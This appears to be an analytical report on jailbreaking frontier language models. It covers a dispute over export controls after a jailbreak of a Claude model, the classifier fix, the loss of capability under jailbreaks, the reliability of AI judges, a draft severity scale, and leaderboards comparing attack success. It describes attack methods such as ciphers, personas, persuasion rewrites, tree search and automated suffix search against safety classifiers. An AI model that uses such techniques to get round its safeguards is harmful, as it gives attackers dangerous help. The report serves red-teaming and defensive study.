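The Amazon finding doesn't contradict the results of those tests either. The testers had tried recognisable attacks on Fable 5, while Amazon's researchers, as Moussouris describes it, asked for ordinary defensive work. Even a well-run search for a universal jailbreak could provide very little evidence about whether someone would soon find a gap of this kind. Anthropic had reported two narrow jailbreaks from its public bounty, so another one shouldn't have been very surprising.

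Public use also did not confirm that Fable 5 had no universal jailbreak, because people had less than four days to look for one before the shutdown.

### The government's reasons

Officials described a much more serious failure than Moussouris or Anthropic did. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If true, this would have given the public access to the skills measured in the Firefox test. No published evidence supports the claim, and it conflicts with what is known of Amazon's paper. But the other five companies' findings are not public, so outsiders can't rule it out completely.

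Anthropic complained that the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models, but an administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the level of Mythos. On this view, even a modest weakness in a model's safeguards matters more when the model is much more capable. That principle is reasonable, but it is less persuasive if the weakness gives access only to work that ordinary models can do.

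Anthropic's behaviour seems to have influenced the government's order almost as much as the jailbreak did. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by moving to repair the flaw or pause access, and called the company "overly confident". Several sources told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic that the launch would be the first test of a new executive order on AI.

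A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said it had received no details to act on. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official replied that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic had said publicly that it expected jailbreaks, so the real disagreement is over whether a developer should release such a model knowing its safeguards are imperfect.

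Worries about China may also have played a part. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the White House suspected an organisation linked to China had gained access to Mythos. According to Nolan's summary of the same reporting, officials thought the group had used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned of this, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it with the company. The suspicion would explain why the government used export controls, but it remains unproven.

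In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that he attributed the order to the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. He confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require such a review.

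The case for caution is stronger than the one officials made in public. In about two days, the UK institute had extended a jailbreak that worked on single questions to parts of longer attacks. Officials looking at Amazon's report on Friday couldn't be sure that the technique it described would stay as narrow as it looked. A short pause while experts checked would have been easier to defend than a ban on foreign users with no published explanation.

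### The critics' case

Many security specialists thought the order hurt the people it was meant to protect. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the behaviour described in Amazon's paper without making the model worse at repairing software, and that attackers could turn to foreign and open-weight models beyond the reach of US export controls. More than 100 security specialists, led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, their letter described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws.

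That last claim is the weakest part of their argument. In Anthropic's tests, the underlying model far outperformed Opus 4.8 at building exploits, and the UK institute judged it more proficient at attacking small, weakly defended networks than any other publicly available model it had tested. The letter is more convincing about the jailbreak, but according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so their agreement with her adds little independent evidence about what the paper contained.

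After Bloomberg published the order, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raised separate legal objections to it. The Commerce Department had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet the order restricted foreign nationals from every country and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also questions whether letting someone type a prompt and read the answer amounts to exporting the model, since the user never sees its weights or code. The government could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, a risk Anthropic has often warned about.

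The order could also affect how developers handle future jailbreaks. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

### The repair and the return

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let approved organisations, including their foreign employees, resume using Mythos 5, the less restricted model, but left the limits on Fable 5 in place. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the worry was who could use the model, because it went only to organisations the government had vetted. The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored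 Fable 5 the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

By then, Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks to officials quickly. It also opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks, and began drafting a jailbreak severity scale with other companies.

The technical fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that the few answers that still get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* gave the figure as 99.9 percent, but Anthropic's post states only that it is over 99 percent. The percentage covers only the technique Amazon reported, and Anthropic gave no figure for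 adaptive attacks on the new classifier.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to reconcile with the order, since Kessler had named CAISI as the body that assesses such risks. However, the researchers may have reached their conclusion only after the shutdown, and CAISI's own account doesn't appear to be public.

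Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and to some extent it did. Anthropic acknowledged more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, and said it would try to reduce them. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their ordinary defensive work.

The repair probably kept very little from attackers, because blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own retest showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws.

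## When does a successful jailbreak matter?

A jailbreak is dangerous only if it produces correct answers that the attacker couldn't easily get elsewhere. Most public claims of jailbreaks leave out the facts a reader would need to judge that.

### Questions to ask about a claim

It helps to ask these questions in order, because a bad answer to an early one often makes the later ones unimportant.

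1. Did the named model write the answer? A screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation may show an answer from Opus 4.8, for example. The full conversation, including any notice of a switch, would usually settle this.
2. Is the answer correct? Someone with the right expertise has to check, as the explosives experts did for the BBC.
3. Does the answer go beyond what a search engine or a weaker model gives? The claimant can find out by sending the plain request to the same model and to some weaker ones. Opus 4.6, for instance, answered some of the independent researcher's requests with no jailbreak at all.
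4. Does the technique work on other tasks? The claimant should choose a list of requests before testing and report the successes out of the whole list.
5. Can someone else reproduce it? An outside tester needs the prompt, the model's settings and the number of failed tries, all of which the claimant can share privately.

A claim that fails the third test can still deserve a developer's attention, because the same technique may also work on requests whose answers are hard to find. A tester has to try the technique on such requests before concluding that it is harmless.

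### Do jailbroken models give worse answers?

Many jailbreaks make a model decode disguised text, stay in character or follow odd rules while it works on the real question. The resulting loss of ability is called the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues that tried eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90 percent, depending on the attack. The higher figures could give developers some comfort, since an attacker who got past the safeguards might end up with a much less capable model.

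Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested whether this still holds for newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, mostly from bug bounty participants and expert testers, to five Claude models: Haiku 4.5, two versions of Sonnet (4 and 4.5) and two of Opus (4.5 and 4.6). Nineteen of the jailbreaks hid the text in some kind of cipher. The questions were harmless multiple-choice ones from five existing tests, mainly of biology. For each jailbreak the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, because a real attacker would also look for the wording that gets the best answers. They measured the loss as

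tax = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ normal accuracy)

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and strongest models, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all the jailbreaks. Opus 4.6 ran at its maximum reasoning effort.

| Test | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (very hard science) | 64.6 | 39.1 | 92.4 | 87.3 |
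| WMDP Bio (knowledge related to biological weapons) | 82.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 | 87.8 |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9 | 32.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 53.7 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning) | 57.6 | 39.7 | 97.0 | 73.2 |

Averaged over the five tests, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7 percent. Most of the loss for Opus came from CloningScenarios. On the other four tests, it lost an average of about 3.5 percent.

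An attacker cares more about how accurate a jailbroken model still is than about how much accuracy the jailbreak removed. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored 87.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.2 percent without a jailbreak. The jailbroken model beat Sonnet 4.5's normal score on all five tests. So even with reduced accuracy, a jailbroken strong model can give an attacker better help than a weaker model gives without a jailbreak.

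This is partly because stronger models are better at reading disguised prompts. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Jailbreaks also seem to reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond and 12.0 percent on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. The researchers call this pattern suggestive because they had only five tests to compare.

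These averages cover many jailbreaks that no longer work. To find the ones that still do, the researchers used the jailbreaks to send 25 harmful biology requests to the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. Some complex ciphers got 52 to 92 percent of requests through, but they reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. The exception was an automated attack from Davies and colleagues, which searches for added text that makes a classifier miss a harmful request. It got 92 to 100 percent of the requests through and reduced each model's accuracy by less than 5 percent. Versions of the attack that were more effective against the classifier didn't make the answers any worse.

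Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't count on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe to release. Their conclusion is easier to trust because it removes an argument their own employer might have used. It also changes how to interpret the classifier research from January, in which one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond by more than half. A loss that large now looks more like the result of an older model and a clumsy disguise than a lasting protection.

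But multiple-choice tests probably make the loss of ability look smaller than it would be for an attacker. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on a test with four options. If only accuracy above that level counts, Haiku 4.5 lost 64 percent of its ability on GPQA Diamond, and Opus 4.6 lost 8 percent. In the two-step versions of the test, the researchers also gave the model the answer options in plain text, which someone hiding a harmful request from a filter might not be able to do. The tests also covered only Claude models.

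The tax may also be much higher when a model works alone on a long task. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The model used tools and delegated work to copies of itself. Nine jailbreaks lowered its score by 40 percent on average, with losses ranging from 1.7 to 75.6 percent. By default, the model decoded a disguised instruction once and then did everything else in plain text, where a monitor could read it. The researchers had to push it to keep using the cipher, and it complied only some of the time. The 40 percent average therefore reflects one rather awkward way of attacking an agent, and a skilled attacker might find a better one.

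### Can an AI judge tell whether an attack worked?

Researchers can't pay experts to read thousands of answers, so most use a judge, an automated system that marks each answer as a success or a failure. Early judges looked for refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success, even if it was useless. Newer judges mostly use a language model, but their definitions of success vary. For example, JailbreakRadar can count an incomplete or fictionalised answer if it makes useful progress on the request, while JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete one.

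*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges with human labels on two datasets. One had 400 answers, including refusals, from four older models such as GPT-4. The other had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini and left out refusals, so it contained more ambiguous cases. Five of the judges ran on the same language model, so differences between them came mainly from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, uses its own trained classifier.

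The best judge, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its judgments matched people's on 92.3 percent of the first dataset and 95.2 percent of the second. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, matched people's judgments on 89.5 and 93.0 percent. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict from a model, was among the weakest.

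On the second dataset, JailbreakBench's labels matched the human labels 85.5 percent of the time. People had marked only 73 of the 330 answers as successes, so labeling every answer a failure would have scored 78 percent. Of the answers JailbreakBench labeled successes, people had marked only 64.7 percent as successes. Mu's figures imply that it labeled about 85 answers as successes, of which about 30 were wrong, and missed about 18 real ones. Because these errors partly cancelled out, its overall success rate would have been 26 percent, compared with 22 percent from the human labels, even though more than a third of its individual "successes" were mistakes.

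Mu compared the judges with people but not with each other, though their error counts give a range for how often they disagreed. On the second dataset, JADES made about 16 errors and JailbreakBench about 48. Each answer has only two possible labels, so the two judges must have given different verdicts on between about 32 and 64 of the 330 answers, or 10 to 19 percent.

The effect on a published success rate depends heavily on how often the attack really works:

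measured rate = (real rate × share of successes the judge catches) + (real failure rate × share of failures it wrongly calls successes)

On the first dataset, JADES wrongly counted 5.8 percent of failures as successes, and Mu's other figures imply that it caught about 90 percent of real successes. If an attack works half the time, a judge with those error rates would report a 48 percent success rate, which is close enough for most purposes. If the attack works 1 percent of the time, the same judge would report nearly 7 percent, and most of the reported successes would be false. The overcount is probably smaller in practice, since failed attacks on a well-defended model usually end in a plain refusal, which is easy to recognise.

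Human checking matters most for the low success rates reported for the newest models. The automated red-team study of Fable 5 required four of five AI judges to agree, which should remove many false successes, but fewer if the judges make the same mistakes. Small differences in success rates between papers that used different judges mean very little.

The human labels have limits too. The annotators of the first dataset agreed well but not perfectly, and Mu counted as successes the answers they had marked partly successful. Each dataset also came from the team behind one of the judges, although JADES did best on both. More importantly, a judge that reads an answer doesn't test whether the instructions work, so even perfect agreement with human readers would leave the second and third questions about a jailbreak claim largely unanswered.

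### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have long rated security flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent during the dispute over Fable 5. When Anthropic restored the model, it published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS). According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic's drafting partners include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had reported the Fable 5 jailbreak.

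An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets it works on | A single software flaw | Many kinds of attack |
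| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponisation reflects how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak might give expert hackers valuable help but work only in the hands of an expert prompter. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If a jailbroken model produces ten possible exploits and only an expert could tell which one works, the capability gain score falls because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

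The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Anthropic gave CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a database attack found in common tutorials.

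If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Without this rule, a technique that was public, easy and broad could get a high total from the other axes even though it gave attackers nothing new.

Assessors can raise the level set by the total if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single very damaging output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with other known ones.

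Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers, and it became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. Someone who did essentially the same thing today would gain no capability, because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the scoring would stop at CJS-0.

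Log4Shell also shows why assessors need to be able to raise a score. Even in 2021, a technique that could find only that flaw would have scored zero for breadth, yet the flaw alone could have justified an emergency response.

### Problems with the scale

The scale gives both sides of a dispute the same questions, but they can still disagree about the facts. If Anthropic's retest is right, and much weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, then the capability gain was zero and the Fable 5 jailbreak was CJS-0. If officials were right that companies had unlocked the model's full cyber abilities, the rating would be close to the top. A developer that wants a low rating therefore benefits most from arguing that the capability gain was small. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the assessor has scored the axes.

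Because severity is also judged against existing tools, a jailbreak can become less severe without being fixed. If a competitor releases a model that finds the same flaws and has weaker safeguards, jailbreaking other models gives attackers less added capability. This comparison is useful when a developer is deciding whether to shut down a model today, since a shutdown achieves little if attackers can switch to another one. But it is a poor measure of total danger over time. Each company could correctly report that its jailbreaks added nothing to what was already available, while the help available to attackers kept growing. At the least, a rating needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison.

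Small gains can also add up within one attack. If an attack has 20 independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 12 percent of the time. If a jailbroken model raises the chance for each step to 95 percent, the attack succeeds about 36 percent of the time. An assessor looking at any one step might reasonably call the gain negligible, and rounding it down to zero would end the scoring. Anthropic's draft lets assessors raise the level when jailbreaks combine, but they would first have to know what else the attacker was using.

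Another problem with adding the scores is that very different jailbreaks can get the same total. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A public, effortless prompt that helps novices a little with a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A secret, hard-to-use technique that gives experts powerful help with almost everything might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The equal totals aren't absurd, since many more people could use the public prompt, but a government worried about a well-funded foreign intelligence service would care far more about the secret technique.

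Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous against an agent that controls a company's production systems than against a customer service chatbot. The newsletter's author expects most organisations to skip adding that context, as many did with CVSS. US government agencies once set repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores, but the author reports that they now also consider whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

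The security company 0DIN instead measures how much prohibited content the model produces on subjects such as nerve agents, illegal drugs and copyrighted books. Its scale, described in *JEF framework expansion giving back to the AI safety community*, combines that with how widely the technique applies and how easily someone can redirect it to other subjects, and gives a score from 0 to 10. The scale covers subjects outside computer security and doesn't depend on what rival models can do. But a complete answer copied from a public source could score well for content while giving an attacker nothing new. Anthropic's zero rule is meant for such cases, so a jailbreak can score high on 0DIN's scale and very low on Anthropic's.

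The most common worry is who does the scoring. Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI developers to software vendors rating their own flaws, and recommends that a body such as OWASP take it over. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in the outcome, but outside testers describe a similar problem. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to reports from FAR.AI, the nonprofit he leads, but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee they will act. A shared scale would make those disputes easier to follow, but it wouldn't give the person reporting a jailbreak any say in the rating.

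The idea had spread beyond Anthropic by November. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much as Anthropic's draft does. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, so its backing could help competitors use the same terms, but it doesn't make the scoring independent of the companies whose models are scored.

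## How hard are today's models to break under equal conditions?

The best-defended frontier models are now hard to jailbreak for help with weapons or cyberattacks, while others can still be broken with cheap combinations of public tricks. Launch-day jailbreak claims can't show how models compare, because each attacker uses a different method. Several outside testers have each applied one procedure to many models and measured the result in hours of expert work, dollars, or success per attempt. These units can't be converted into one another, and each leaves out something that matters to a real attacker.

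### Hours of expert work

Davies' comparison of ten minutes with more than seven hours comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which times its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak that works on a high share of harmful requests. Both models in the comparison were tested with requests about biological misuse, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one. The finished attacks worked about equally well, but the one for the later model took roughly forty times as long to find.

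The time needed to jailbreak a model can also vary widely by subject. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. Across different developers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. UK AISI explains that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only one kind of misuse. Some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, even on a subject covered by safeguards.

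Time is "a pretty rough metric", as Davies says. Each figure is now more than a year old and comes from one team attacking one model, with no range to show how much luck mattered. The team also improves with practice, so seven hours in the later test may represent more resistance than seven hours would have in the earlier one. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but a novice who is given a finished jailbreak needs hardly any time. The institute also cautions that a model's compliance doesn't make its answer accurate or usable by a novice.

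### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard mostly replaces the expert with an automated search and measures what the search costs. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit of 67 techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by giving it a fictional setting, and 21 strengthen an attack, for example by adding a persona. Another 17 change the form of the text, and the remaining 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. All the resulting attacks are static, since even the follow-ups stay the same whatever the model answers.

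The team wrote 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests with little legitimate use, which outside experts reviewed, and half state their harmful purpose more openly. Running every combination on every goal would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on 8 goals in a domain. It tested those that worked on at least half of the 8 on a set of 24, and those that passed that stage on all 72. FAR.AI then applied its three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak to the results on all 72 goals.

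In July 2026, the team compared four models on 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, none found for biology |
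| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, none found for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Above $14,200 in every domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Above $14,200 in every domain |

FAR.AI's headline figures, $58 and $278, are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, but has to pay to confirm that it works reliably. The last column estimates that cost, correcting for jailbreaks that are minor variations on the same idea. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI wrote that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300", which is true of Gemini only by the first measure. It also said that a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the technical report records no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5 from either the random or the expert combinations. Both measures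 rank the models in the same order, and a few hundred dollars is still a very low price.

Differences in filtering probably explain much of the biology result. When the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, Gemini's filters blocked nearly all the biology requests and at most 3 percent in any other domain. Grok's filters blocked about four fifths of the biology requests, 39 percent of the chemical ones, and few or none of the rest. Fable 5's filters blocked everything. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters blocked most requests about biology and cyberattacks but relatively few in the other three domains, where the model itself refused almost all of them. This fits UK AISI's finding that biology gets the most protection.

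The scoring may also partly explain the biology result, because the automated judges missed a third of the biology answers that people had marked as successes. If they missed that share of every jailbreak's answers, a technique that worked on all 72 goals would score about 67 percent and fall short of the threshold. But the misses may be concentrated among weaker answers, in which case a strong jailbreak would still have passed.

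The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound, and it is the same wherever the random search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. It therefore depends on the size of the search and can't rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning resembles the "rule of three": if none of n random samples has some property, one can be 95 percent confident that the true share is below about

3 / n

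With 1,000 combinations, that is 0.3 percent, so about 300,000 of the more than 100 million possible combinations could still work without contradicting the result. FAR.AI expects an attacker who searches at random to spend at least $14,200 before finding one that works, if one exists. A cleverer search might cost much less.

Conditions weren't perfectly equal, but the main difference worked against the two winners, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues first screened them at medium reasoning, while Grok and Gemini ran at high, and models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. More seriously, the team left out adaptive attacks, which it describes as more expensive but particularly effective against the best-defended models. Readers can therefore use the leaderboard to identify a weak model with some confidence, which is the purpose of the Minimal Standard for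 Safeguards that FAR.AI built on it, but it gives much less information about how long a strong model would withstand a patient expert.

### Success per attempt

A third approach measures how often a single attempt works. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security company Gray Swan, does this for 54 models with attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private and takes its attacks from public contests. In tests reported in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke on 1.4 percent of attempts about chemical weapons and 2.9 percent of those about biological ones. The figures were 2.3 and 3.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. All three did slightly worse on biology, which was the best-guarded subject in FAR.AI's tests. The two sets of tests used different requests and attacks, so this doesn't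 show that biological safeguards have weakened.

The contests use human attackers, who can adapt. Gray Swan relaunched them in October with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). In the contest held from 16 to 27 November, participants attacked 24 models. Attempts succeeded 0.3 percent of the time against the hardest to break, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4 percent against the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

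Gray Swan also publishes much larger totals, with 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, or 2.8 percent. These totals cover 26 models, so they don't match the November contest, and they don't include all of Gray Swan's contests, which have tested 147 models. Each message from a participant counts as one attempt. A participant who builds up to a single harmful answer over twenty messages therefore has a success rate of 5 percent, even if the method works every time.

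Models can also rank differently depending on whether the attacker gets one message or a whole conversation, so a single percentage can't show how well a model resists both. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models both ways for Cisco, which sells security products. The two tests produced different rankings and different patterns of failure.

### Static disguises and adaptive search

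The automated study in which AI judges confirmed 620 harmful answers from Fable 5 tested several kinds of attack on the same requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports the results of an expanded version from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), which adds the newer Fable 5.1. The expanded version used 7,826 harmful requests on topics from fraud and malware to misinformation and child safety.

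Franco compared four kinds of attack. Static disguises include encodings, split-up text and fixed role-play. Persuasion attacks rewrite each request once to include a plausible justification. In iterative refinement, an attacking model uses each refusal to revise the request and tries again. In tree search, the attacking model develops several versions at once, drops the weak ones and builds on the rest. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

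| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement (some categories only) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Each model in the first row faced almost 47,000 attempts, and static disguises almost never worked against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Tree search succeeded about 50 times as often on Opus 4.8 and more than 100 times as often on Fable 5. Part of that difference arises because one "attempt" at tree search can include many prompts.

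Despite this result, static attacks still work on some frontier models. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with hundreds of static combinations in the same year. Franco tried only six simple disguises on models from one developer, and that developer had probably trained its models against most of them.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Franco got hundreds of harmful answers from it. The results are compatible because FAR.AI required one technique to work on three quarters of a heavily guarded domain, while Franco counted each harmful answer across a much wider range of subjects. The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. Persuasion and tree search together succeeded on 0.28 percent of cybersecurity attempts against Fable 5, compared with 9.24 percent against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where 21.7 percent of attempts succeeded.

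Fable 5.1 was less robust than Fable 5. Under persuasion and tree search combined, attacks succeeded 2.72 percent of the time on Fable 5, 5.76 percent on Opus 4.8 and 8.19 percent on Fable 5.1. For requests about psychological manipulation, the success rate on Fable 5.1 reached 45.6 percent. However, Franco had switched to a newer attacking model for that round, so a better attacker may explain part of the difference. He trusts the direction of the change more than its size. People also haven't checked the AI judges' verdicts at scale.

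Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from giving no answer. It returned some text for 56 percent of the attempts, compared with 91 percent for Opus 4.8 and 76 percent for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7 percent of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1 percent on Opus 4.8. Franco concludes that the gap between them comes mostly from how often they decline to engage. That describes the models' behaviour fairly but understates the safeguard, because an empty reply may well come from a filter and still means the attack failed. Under persuasion, the models differed even among answered attempts, with success rates of 0.7 percent on Fable 5, 3.1 percent on Opus 4.8 and 9.5 percent on Fable 5.1.

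Empty replies hurt legitimate users, though, and success rates alone don't measure that harm. A model that refused everything would come first on FAR.AI's leaderboard, on Gray Swan's tracker and in Franco's tables. *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces a Safety Index designed to avoid this. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Four of its five parts come from existing public tests. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether refusals hold when requests use common jailbreak techniques.

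The index is an imperfect measure of jailbreak resistance because its combined score can rise when a model answers more harmless questions, even if the model is no harder to break. The score therefore can't be read as an attack success rate. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions. It tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs models with published weights on its own machines without safety classifiers. Attackers can do the same with those weights, so the comparison is realistic about what they face, but it doesn't show whether one model's refusal training is better than another's.

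### Why a low success rate isn't safety

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The formula for many people attacking a new model on its first day applies to one person's repeated attempts too. With k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate for chemical weapons is 1.4 percent, so 50 attempts would give a 51 percent chance of at least one success. The table applies the formula to four of Gray Swan's rates.

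| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 | After 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% (GPT-6.1 Terra, contest) | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical) | 13% | 51% | 94% |
| 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon, chemical) | 44% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 11.4% (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, contest) | 70% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

Halving a small success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. That helps, but a script can send 200 prompts in minutes. In one large contest, NIST, the US standards agency, reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, a form of prompt injection, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models.

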